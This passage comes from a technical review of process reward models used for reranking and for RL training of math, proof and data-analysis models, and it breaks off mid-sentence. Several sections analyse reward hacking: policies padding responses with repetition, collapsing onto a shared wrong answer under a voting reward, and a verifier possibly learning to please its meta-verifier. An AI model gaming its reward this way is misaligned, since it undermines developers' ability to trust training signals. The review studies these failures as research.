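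The policy learned from the best of 16 samples, so best-of-16 is the natural reranking test to compare with the training results. The MATH reranking figures come from the 500-problem subset.

| Policy and benchmark | Use | ER-PRM | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | best-of-16 | 88.9% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | training | 79.7% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | best-of-16 | 39.1% | 38.5% | 38.6% |
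| Mistral-7B, MATH | training | 32.5% | 31.5% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | best-of-16 | 88.5% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | training | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B, MATH | best-of-16 | 52.9% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B, MATH | training | 44.7% | 43.8% | 42.8% |

The order is the same for reranking and training in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the reranking results differ by only 0.1 points. But the policy was not trained on the scores themselves, and all the solutions came from the starting model. A policy trained this way can't drift during training towards solutions that the PRM misjudges, so the agreement is weak evidence about PPO or GRPO.

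*Does RLHF Scale?* reports a case where the better reranker was also the better training reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues trained GLM4-9B with a 9-billion-parameter ORM and with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger ORM was the better reranker, and it also led to the better policy with both PPO and GRPO and with both 4 and 16 samples per question. Its policies scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher on average over five benchmarks. The gains from training were much smaller than those from best-of-N with the same reward models. On AlignBench, which tests how well answers suit people's preferences, the smaller reward model led to better policies. Training with the 32-billion-parameter reward model also helped larger policies less, adding 4.4 points on reasoning tasks to a 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 to a 200-billion-parameter one.

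Hou and colleagues also tested PRMs as rerankers. The PRMs beat the ORMs on MATH-500, where the step labels came from, but gave mixed results on science questions and programming. The team therefore trained policies only with ORMs, so the study doesn't show whether the PRMs' lead on math would have carried over to training.

### An improvement in reranking with a loss in training

IPVRM, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, scores tokens with the same formula as PRIME's reward model. PRIME fits only the total score for the whole solution to the outcome, while IPVRM fits the running score after every token to the final outcome. Every running score should therefore be high in a correct solution and low in a wrong one. Over many solutions, the score comes to reflect how often a given beginning leads to a correct answer.

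The team trained the reward models on solutions from the policy they would later train, and used the same policy to generate the solutions for reranking. The reranking and training tests are therefore better matched than in the uPRM experiment. With Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM came first, DPO-RM second and the implicit PRM third, both as rerankers and as training rewards.

The size of the benefit didn't carry over, though. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's single answers were right on 33.2% of MATH-500 problems. Picking the best of four raised this to 41.6% with DPO-RM and 39.6% with the implicit PRM. But in GRPO training, adding either model's scores to checked answers gave worse results than checked answers alone, which reached an average accuracy of 14.5% over five benchmarks. Adding DPO-RM's scores gave 14.0%, and adding the implicit PRM's gave 13.3%. Only IPVRM improved on checked answers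 alone, reaching 16.3%.

Changing the training algorithm reversed the order of the two weaker models. In the paper's own algorithm, DistRL, the policy also learns from the reward model's scores for likely tokens that it didn't write. Training with DistRL gave 14.7% with the implicit PRM and 14.1% with DPO-RM, although DPO-RM remained the better reranker. With only one figure for each model and gaps this small, either order could be due to chance.

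#### Changing only the reward formula

The CRM experiments offer a more direct test, because they hold the reward model fixed and change how its output becomes a reward. CRM estimates h, the chance that a step makes the solution unrecoverable given that all earlier steps were sound. For selection, a solution's score is the product of 1 − h over its steps. For training, each step's reward is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

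so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the selection score. If 1 − h is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for three steps, the product is 0.36, and the rewards of −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69 add up to −1.02, which is the logarithm of 0.36. As with Clip, no reward is positive, so padding doesn't pay.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues then used 1 − h as the reward. The model is exactly as good a reranker as before, because its estimates of h haven't changed, but the trained policy was much worse. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 77.8% to 71.4%, and the average over the three larger benchmarks fell from 52.4% to 45.5%. That loss is bigger than the 5.6-point gap between training with CRM and training with the ordinary PRM.

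The cause of the drop is unclear. A sum of positive rewards should favour long solutions, but the responses became very short. The researchers also tried the logarithm of the ordinary PRM's scores, which, like CRM's reward, is never positive, and the responses again became very short. So neither padding nor the sign of the reward explains the results. The policy trained on 1 − h and the one trained on the PRM's logarithm also have identical accuracies on four of the six benchmarks, which is strange for two separate training runs. The ablation needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

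The comparison between CRM and its rivals also varies both the reward model and the formula for combining step scores. In reranking, the ordinary PRM and PQM scored a solution by its lowest step, a reasonable rule. In training, their step scores were summed, and both policies filled their responses with repetition while the reward rose. Some of CRM's advantage in training may therefore come from avoiding the sum, regardless of how good its step scores are.

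### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

A benchmark that tests how well a PRM finds mistakes might predict training results better than best-of-N does, since a training reward depends on the individual steps. The IPVRM experiments measure mistake-finding, best-of-N and training results for four base models. The table gives IPVRM's lead over DPO-RM in points.

| Base model | Best-of-N | ProcessBench F1 | After GRPO |
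|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.8 | +11.3 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.8 | +6.4 | +1.1 |

IPVRM clearly leads on ProcessBench with all four models, including Qwen3-8B, where the two reward models are practically tied in reranking but two points apart after training. For that model, ProcessBench's error-finding test was more informative than reranking. Neither test predicts the size of the training gain. With Llama-3.2-1B, IPVRM has its second-largest lead on both tests but the smallest training gain, perhaps because a policy that solves under 5% of the problems has few successes to learn from.

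Reward models also rank differently on the two tests. When Gao, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the later parts of each solution, the Qwen3-0.6B IPVRM improved as a reranker on MATH-500, from 45.2% to 46.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving more weight to the early parts lowered the MATH-500 result to 43.1% and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1. Training one policy on each version would show which of the two abilities matters more for a reward.

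Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful without being especially good at locating errors. uPRM averages 48.4 on ProcessBench, well above the 37.2 of the same language model used as a judge without training, but below the best supervised PRMs. The argument would be stronger with a ProcessBench score for sPRM alongside its reranking and training results, because uPRM and sPRM are the matched pair.

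The evidence from larger sets of reward models doesn't involve PRMs. Razin and colleagues found a weak correlation between accuracy and improvement after training, using six reward models that each gave one score to a whole response. Hou's two reward models also scored whole responses, and were trained on a mixture of chat, math and programming data.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly find that PRMs are often better than ORMs for selecting or searching among multi-step solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they find that outcome rewards can do better. They also warn that a reward model's accuracy at telling good responses from bad may not match its performance in best-of-N or in training, and recommend testing it in its intended use.

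The five studies here don't provide enough data to calculate a correlation like Razin's for PRMs, because none trained the same policy on more than a handful of them. The ten PRMs in the uPRM team's best-of-8 test would be a good starting point, and training a single policy on each with three seeds would take 30 runs. But those PRMs scored within 0.8 points of one another as rerankers, which leaves little variation to correlate with training results, so the reranking test would need a weaker generator or more samples per problem.

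## What does a process reward add when final answers can be checked?

When a PRM is used as a reranker, the alternatives are other ways of guessing which answer is right. In training, the correct answer is usually known, so the alternative is to reward the model for matching it.

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a problem. Five share a wrong answer and three are right. Majority voting returns the wrong answer, but reranking with a PRM returns the right one if the PRM gives a right solution the top score. In training, a program that checks final answers identifies all three right solutions with very little compute. The PRM's judgement of which answers are right can then only match the program's or be wrong, which is why an ORM added nothing to the verifiable reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A PRM can still assign finer credit by separating a solution's good steps from its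 bad ones. It can also favour sound reasoning over right answers reached by luck, but final-answer accuracy barely measures that.

Finer credit leaves the goal of training unchanged, which is to get more answers right. Singh and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update already serves this goal. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, the average update from a group of G solutions is

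$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\right] = \lambda_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

where λ is a positive number, so the update points in the direction that raises p fastest. Suppose a right solution contains a pointless detour. A single update rewards the detour along with everything else, but the same detour also turns up in wrong solutions, and over many samples the credit and the blame cancel out. Step scores can separate the detour at once, which makes each update less noisy. Averaging over more samples also reduces noise. Both cost compute, so the value of finer credit depends largely on its price. (The proof covers one problem at a time and ignores clipping.)

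### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out of its large-scale training

In *DeepSeekMath*, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported gains from process supervision. A year later, it trained its reasoning model R1 without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
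- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training pipeline.

The team acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking a model's top answers and guiding a search, but in its large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefits were small compared with the extra compute.

The first two reasons apply to reranking as much as to training, since a reranker also needs steps and labels. Only the third explains why a PRM might succeed in one use and fail in the other. The paper gives no figures for the PRM's size, its effect on accuracy or its overhead, so other researchers can't check this experienced team's account. The team also says that its failures don't prove that the approach can't work. Its claim that reward hacking is inevitable goes further than the evidence. The paper it cites, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, studied scores for whole responses,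 and PRIME later outperformed training on checked answers by using a PRM that kept learning during training.

DeepSeek based its own rewards on fixed rules and on language models that compared each answer with a reference answer. The team found both resistant to reward hacking, although the language-model check worked best for short, well-defined answers.

A reranker also has little room to improve R1's results on some benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a single R1 answer was right 79.8% of the time, and majority voting raised this to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of 64 samples was right on 90.0% of the problems, so even a perfect reranker would have solved only one more problem than voting did, though it could gain more on a harder benchmark.

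### Counting the cost of step scores

Singh and colleagues directly measured the overhead of finer-grained credit in 1,668 training runs on six small models. To compute their main step reward without a learned PRM, they cut each solution at five fixed positions and had the policy complete it several times from each cut. The share of these completions that reached the right answer estimated the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward was the change in this estimate. They added this reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

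This Monte Carlo reward is hard to exploit, because a program checks every continuation against the known answer. But computing it takes many extra tokens. If the cuts divide a solution evenly, a continuation is on average half as long as the solution. Four continuations from each of five cuts then take ten times as many tokens as the solution, or 91% of all tokens generated, which is the share the researchers measured.

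In the first comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on hard MATH problems with numeric answers. After the same number of updates, the policy trained with the Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained only on checked answers. But when each run had generated 12.25 million tokens, the Monte Carlo policy was 14.3 points less accurate, and had made only 50 updates compared with 584 for the other policy.

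The team repeated the comparison with twelve new random seeds and also tried fewer continuations. The last three columns give the difference, in percentage points, from training on checked answers alone.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates made | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
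| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The deficits are smaller at equal training time because continuations take little time to process for their length. The software generates them in large batches, and the policy never trains on them. A run with four continuations per cut used up its tokens in 0.14 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, while a run with checked answers alone took 0.43 hours. The last column compares the policies when the faster run finished.

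The step scores carried information. By a measure that combines an update's direction with its noise, an update with the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as an ordinary one. But it used about eleven times as many tokens, so it was only about 0.15 times as efficient per token. Using one continuation instead of four saved most of the tokens and lost little information. With four, the randomness of the continuations contributed only 4% of the update's mean square.

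#### A longer and fairer test

The 14-point deficit overstates the problem because the runs limited solutions to 380 tokens. At the start, this limit cut off 73% of the policy's solutions, so each policy was partly learning to write shorter solutions. By the end of the token budget, the policy trained on checked answers still ran over the limit in 22% of its solutions. The policy with four continuations per cut ran over in 67%, because it had made too few updates to learn to finish within the limit.

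A later study raised the limit to 768 tokens, which cut off only 20% of the initial solutions. It ran each method with eight seeds and gave them all the same training time, about 1.3 hours on an Nvidia A100, which is how long GRPO with checked answers took to use up its token budget. Training on checked answers raised accuracy from 36.1% to 46.7%. The table gives each step reward's difference from that result, in percentage points.

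| Step reward | Equal training time | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, four continuations per cut | −3.3 | −6.6 |
| Monte Carlo, one continuation per cut | −1.1 | −4.2 |
| VinePPO-style, four updates per batch | −1.1 | −3.0 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | −5.2 | −4.6 |

None of the four did better. With one continuation per cut, the deficit was small enough to be due to chance, and the policy caught up after about 25% more training time. Training on the continuations used every token, but each update took 45 seconds instead of 6.

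The team also tried to assign finer credit without continuations. They used a simple regression on the policy's internal activations to predict the chance of success from each partial solution. With the same number of tokens, crediting each segment with the change in this prediction lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while using the prediction as a baseline raised it by 0.7. Fitting the regression increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the first version trailed by 1.2 points and the second by 0.7.

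Choosing the training problems more carefully raised accuracy more than scoring the steps did. When the researchers favoured problems that the policy was predicted to solve about half the time, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points at equal tokens and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8. The other four models showed no clear gain on the same pool of problems. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of these results. A one-point gain from a process reward over checked answers may therefore only reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

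### A learned PRM in the same setup

The Monte Carlo results are weak evidence about how much compute a learned PRM needs during policy training. A learned PRM processes each solution once and generates no continuations at that stage, because its developers have already collected its labels. Singh and colleagues tried one in a small pilot with three seeds, and it failed for a different reason.

They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B without updating it and turned its step scores into advantages much as *DeepSeekMath* had. Training on checked answers alone gave 40.8% accuracy. Training on the PRM's scores alone gave 4.3%, and the policy almost entirely stopped marking its final answers in the required format. Training on both gave 4.0%.

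The same PRM was harmless as a baseline. Here the policy earned a reward only for right answers, and the researchers subtracted the PRM's score for the text so far. Let s be that text, y the next piece and b(s) the PRM's score. Averaged over everything the policy might write next, the baseline's effect on the update is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = 0$$

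because the probabilities always add up to 1. A wrong score can add noise but can't push the policy in a wrong direction on average. Nor does writing text that the PRM overrates pay. Suppose a filler step raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9 in a solution that ends correctly. The filler's own advantage is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever score it receives, and the next step's advantage is only 0.1.

With this baseline, accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with training on checked answers alone (95% confidence interval for the difference from −2.3 to +1.8), so the PRM had no measurable effect. A baseline can only reduce noise, and GRPO already uses the group's average reward as one.

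In a separate set of runs, Singh and colleagues credited each segment with the change in the PRM's score and added this to the outcome advantage. After 32 updates with a weight of 0.5 on the PRM's credit, the policy's greedy accuracy was 0.9 points below that of training on checked answers alone, a difference that could be chance. It was 9.0 points below with a weight of 2 and 13.3 points below with a weight of 5, although these results come from only three and five seeds. The researchers scored solutions at fixed positions instead of at the step breaks the PRM had learned from, and they had to rebuild part of the PRM, so the released model might do better in its usual setup. In PURE, mixing PRM scores with checked answers had worked better than checked answers alone, so the collapse under this one formula doesn't show that every learned PRM would fail.

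A stronger language model can serve as a teacher in place of a learned scorer. *What Broke & Why* describes a reward that compares the policy's probability for each token with the teacher's, on text the policy has written. This gives credit at every token without a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. However, the method requires a teacher that is good at the task, and the policy also learns the teacher's mistakes.

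### Would larger models or another recipe change the result?

Singh and colleagues acknowledge most of the obvious objections. Their equal-compute experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning can behave differently at larger scales. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it substantially improved those of models with 32 billion or more. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore recommends using large models to test reinforcement learning from a base model.

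At 7 billion parameters, Singh and colleagues report results only for equal numbers of updates. They tried different weights on the Monte Carlo reward across 43 runs, with three to five seeds per weight, and no weight gave a larger average gain than rewarding checked answers alone. The step reward did better in two runs with a Phi-4 model, by 9.3 and 8.0 points, but each used a single seed.

Most runs were also short, with at most a few hundred updates. Finer credit might help more later, once a policy has learned what is easy to learn, but the longer study offers little support for this. Its VinePPO-style variant improved fastest at first, was level with ordinary GRPO by the time it had used its tokens, and then plateaued while GRPO kept improving.

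#### Problems the policy never solves

Agrawal and colleagues improved accuracy by using a learned PRM on problems where every sampled solution was wrong. Singh and colleagues tried the Monte Carlo reward on a set of problems where 89% of the groups had identical outcomes, nearly all of them wrong. Training on checked answers raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while training with the step reward lowered it by 1.7. With three seeds, this result is only suggestive, but a plausible explanation is that if a policy almost never solves a problem, its continuations almost always fail too, so they can't be used to tell which steps made progress. A learned PRM can score a step as sound even if no sampled continuation succeeds.

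A stronger model could write the continuations instead, as in *Rewarding Progress*. Singh and colleagues tried this with a math-specialized model of similar size to the policy, again at equal updates. With three seeds, it gained 5.1 points over checked answers, but with eight, the gain shrank to 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to +5.2. The method may still help, but this experiment can't confirm it.

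#### How much weight to give the step reward

The effect of a step reward depends heavily on its weight. At low weights, training with the Monte Carlo reward came within three points of the greedy accuracy reached with checked answers, after 32 updates and over 14 seeds. At the highest weight, it caused the 12-point loss described earlier. During that loss, the reward's update still pointed almost exactly along an independent estimate of the best direction for adding step-level credit, but the policy had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as in the low-weight runs. The loss is therefore more likely to have come from over-optimization than from a reward that pointed the wrong way.

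These equal-update runs also stopped each continuation after 200 tokens, although a solution could run to 380. This probably led them to underestimate the chance of success for continuations that started early in a solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that estimates from sampled continuations are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them. The equal-compute runs avoided this problem by letting continuations use the rest of the solution's token limit.

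*SCRIBE* (2026), which covers tool-using models, also reports that the weight given to the process reward strongly affects accuracy. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a weighted average of a process reward and an outcome reward. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 92.1% when the process reward had 10% of the weight, 95.8% at 30%, 91.0% at 50% and 82.7% at 70%. The comparison didn't include a run with the outcome reward alone, so it shows which of these weights worked best but not whether adding the process reward helped.

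#### VinePPO's contrary result

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that step-level credit from sampled continuations saved time. They kept PPO but, in place of its value model, had the policy finish the solution nine times from every step. With V for the resulting estimate of success, a step's advantage is

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where the reward r is zero until the answer check at the end. On MATH and GSM8K, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO nevertheless reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger.

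Unlike GRPO, however, PPO already uses a second network to assign finer credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues show that this network performed poorly. When they had it choose the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. VinePPO's time advantage over PPO therefore shows that good step credit beats bad step credit. The comparison with GRPO gave both methods 64 solutions per training question but didn't count the compute VinePPO used for its continuations, so it is closer to Singh's comparison at equal updates than to the ones at equal compute.

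The recipes also differ in ways that could favour either side.

| | VinePPO | VinePPO-style variant of Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 1.1B and 7B math models, fine-tuned on the task | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Continuations start from | every reasoning step | five fixed positions |
| Continuations per starting point | 9 | 4 |
| Solutions per batch | 512 | 64 |
| KL penalty | yes | no |
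| Timed against | PPO | GRPO |

The two teams also got different results when they varied the number of continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that raising it from one to three to nine improved accuracy and made training faster overall, whereas Singh and colleagues saw the smallest loss with one. Sample reuse may partly explain the difference, because PPO updates repeatedly on each batch and so spreads the compute spent on continuations over several updates. When Singh and colleagues made four updates per batch in a three-seed pilot, the Monte Carlo reward gained 7.7 points at equal tokens, but training on checked answers lost 5.9. Reusing samples therefore suits step-level credit better than it suits GRPO, although Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned GRPO further to make it stable.

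Settling the disagreement would require running the original VinePPO recipe against a well-tuned GRPO for the same number of GPU-hours, which neither team did. Even if VinePPO won, it might not be the fastest way to get step-level credit, since PRIME reached about the same accuracy as VinePPO in less than a tenth of the time in Cui and colleagues' comparison.

#### Longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from math solutions of a few hundred tokens. Step-level rewards should help more when a task takes many actions and ends in a single success or failure. *RLAnything* (2026) trains agents on tasks such as operating a desktop computer, together with a reward model that judges their steps and improves during training. The paper reports that this reward model alone gave a stronger learning signal than checked outcomes did with standard GRPO. Each extra sample also takes more compute on longer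 tasks, so the two signals still need to be compared at equal compute.

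## What is known where a right final answer is unavailable or not enough?

Most of the comparisons so far counted right final answers on math problems with an answer key. For some purposes, people also need the reasoning to be sound. Other tasks, such as proofs, have no final answer to check. The main studies of proofs and of data-analysis agents each use one scorer for both selection and training, but neither measures the two gains with the same policy on the same tasks. For sound reasoning and code, the evidence comes from training alone.

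### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A reward for right answers also pays for lucky ones. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write α for the chance that a policy's reasoning is valid and ε for the chance that invalid reasoning still ends on the right answer. The expected reward is then about

$$\alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha)$$

With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.64. Training can raise it by making the reasoning valid more often, or by making invalid reasoning reach the right answer more often. The team used the language model Claude to check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with right answers. This is a trace error like the one Uesato and colleagues measured, except that a model judged the reasoning.

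The PROF method uses a PRM during training but keeps its scores out of the reward. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program sorts them into right and wrong. PROF selects four for the update, as close as possible to two right and two wrong. To choose them, it averages the PRM's step scores for each solution. It keeps the right solutions with the highest averages, discarding any with a single step or with 30 or more. Among the wrong solutions, the PROF-POS version picks at random, and the PROF-BOTH version keeps those with the lowest averages. GRPO then trains the policy on these four solutions, with a reward based only on the program's check of the answer.

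Suppose five right solutions average 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three wrong ones average 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. PROF-BOTH keeps the right solutions at 0.95 and 0.9 and the wrong ones at 0.4 and 0.2. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The PRM is in effect a reranker inside the training loop. Only the order of its scores matters, and a high score can't make a wrong answer pay. (The paper's pseudocode, read literally, keeps the wrong solutions with the highest averages, which contradicts its text and looks like a sign error.)

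The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks. In the third column, the same PRM's average step score is part of the reward.

| Policy | Checked answers only | Average step score added | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the score to the reward lowered accuracy for all three policies, and the 7B model's solutions became long and repetitive. Filtering with PROF-POS raised accuracy for all three by 0.7 to 3.0 points.

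The runs that used only checked answers sampled four solutions per problem while PROF sampled eight, which gave PROF an advantage. But a filter that discarded solutions at random did only slightly better than plain GRPO, and PROF kept a lead of almost two points when Ye and colleagues compared the methods at equal estimated compute. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the PRM's ranking. When PROF chose its four solutions from larger pools, up to 16, accuracy first rose and then fell, which suggests that stricter filtering can also select for the PRM's mistakes.

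The evidence on soundness is weaker. Claude found flaws in the reasoning behind 8% of the right answers from the policy trained with GRPO alone and 6% of those from the PROF policy. If these problems are comparable to the earlier sample, training on checked answers removed most of the flawed reasoning by itself, and the PRM removed a little more. Part of the difference may come from fuller writing rather than fewer mistakes, because the audit counted skipped steps as flaws and the PROF policy writes more steps. At these rates, a two-point gap is only twice its standard error with about 1,300 audited solutions per policy.

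The team also took problems that both policies had solved and sampled eight completions from each step. On all five benchmarks, completions from the PROF policy's steps succeeded more often. The answer was therefore easier to reach from those steps, but the steps themselves may still have been wrong. The study did not test reranking.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) is a more controlled study, using logic problems where the reward can include a comparison of a solution's reasoning with a reference. After reinforcement learning on final answers alone, the model was worse than before at abductive problems, which require explaining an observation. Giving the comparison 20% of the reward's weight restored its performance. This is evidence that accurate feedback on reasoning helps, but the study used no learned PRM, so it doesn't show whether a PRM's scores are accurate enough.

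### Training without an answer key

When the right answers are unknown, a PRM can be the whole reward. In *ScalePRM*, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each training solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and a majority vote labeled each step. The team used these labels to train a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes a reason and a verdict for every step, then a verdict on the whole solution. That final verdict was the policy's reward, subject to strict rules on format.

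The resulting policy averaged 47.4% across six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on checked answers. Its lead averages 2.3 points on the three largest benchmarks. If the gain is real, it probably comes from not rewarding right answers reached through bad reasoning, but the experiments measured only accuracy.

Another PRM from the same project judged steps without giving written reasons. It was slightly better at finding the first mistake on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7, but the policy trained with it averaged only 44.1%. Again, the PRM that was better at locating errors was not the one that trained the better policy.

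The team also tried majority voting as a reward, counting a solution as right if it agreed with most of the 16 solutions to the same problem. At first this worked about as well as checked answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting used only for selection avoids this collapse, because the generator is frozen and can't learn to agree with itself.

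### Proofs

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but proofs in ordinary language have no such check, and voting doesn't work on proofs either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to verify ordinary-language proofs. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

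Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs to train the verifier. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. A verifier that correctly scores a bad proof as 0 therefore earns the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist.

The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults listed in the verifier's analysis are real and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

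#### Training the proof writer

The verifier's score then became the reward for a proof generator. The generator also had to grade its own proof. Leaving aside a check of the format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of its self-analysis. A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. A rigorous proof with an accurate self-analysis earns 1. This makes it worthwhile for the generator to look for faults and fix them before it finishes.

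As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. Shao and colleagues kept the verifier ahead of the generator by using more compute to label each proof than a single check takes. The verifier writes many analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks several times whether the reported faults are real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. The verifier then trains on the new labels.

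If a single analysis has a 20% chance of noticing a certain gap in a proof, sixteen independent analyses have a 2.8% chance of all missing it. But analyses by one model are not independent, and repeating them doesn't help with a fault that the model never detects. The generator also starts each round from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same faults. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The paper says these labels agreed well with experts' judgements but gives no rate of agreement.

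The verifier's analysis may point to a particular step, but the policy receives one number for the whole proof, so GRPO credits every part of it equally and extra steps don't add reward. This makes the verifier closer in form to an ORM than to a step scorer. Unlike a standard ORM, it learns from expert judgements of the reasoning, much like the ORM that Lightman and colleagues trained to pass a solution only if every step was correct.

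#### Selection and the competition results

At test time, the trained generator also verified its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It kept the proofs with the best average scores, revised them to address the reported faults, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

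Because experts graded these proofs for rigour, the results show sound reasoning and not just right answers. They don't show how much came from training and how much from selection and rewriting. Separating these effects would require running the same search with the generator from before training, or with the same generator trained on another reward, and the paper reports neither. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a test of single attempts on 91 problems, but that test relied on the team's own verifier, which the generator had been trained to score well on.

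Other teams have since used parts of this method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier to reward a verifier, and accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks pass. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter proof writer without step rewards. A language model graded each whole proof from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme for that problem. Both this reward and scores on two proof benchmarks rose during training. The proof writer first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so its final ability doesn't come from the grades alone.

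### Agents that analyse data

At each step, a data-analysis agent writes code, runs it and reads the result. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that existing PRMs reward steps whose code runs without an error message but computes the wrong thing. They also penalize harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and then looking up the right one.

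The team's 4-billion-parameter PRM, DataPRM, can run its own code to test a step before scoring it. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake the agent can recover from, and 0 to a mistake it can't. For the selection test, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 16 attempts at each task.

| Selection method | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 23.1% | 38.0% |
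| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 24.4% | 36.9% |
| The agent's own model as judge | 24.4% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 20.5% | 29.1% |
| DataPRM | 25.6% | 40.9% |

DataPRM came first on both benchmarks, but by small margins. On ScienceAgentBench, it led voting by two of 78 tasks. The clearer result is that the math PRM did much worse than voting, although it is 18 times the size of DataPRM. On DABStep, it did worse when choosing from 16 attempts than from eight. Running code accounts for only part of DataPRM's advantage, since a version that judged steps by reasoning alone reached 38.9% on DABStep.

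#### The combined reward

For training, Qiu and colleagues combined the average step score with a check of the final result:

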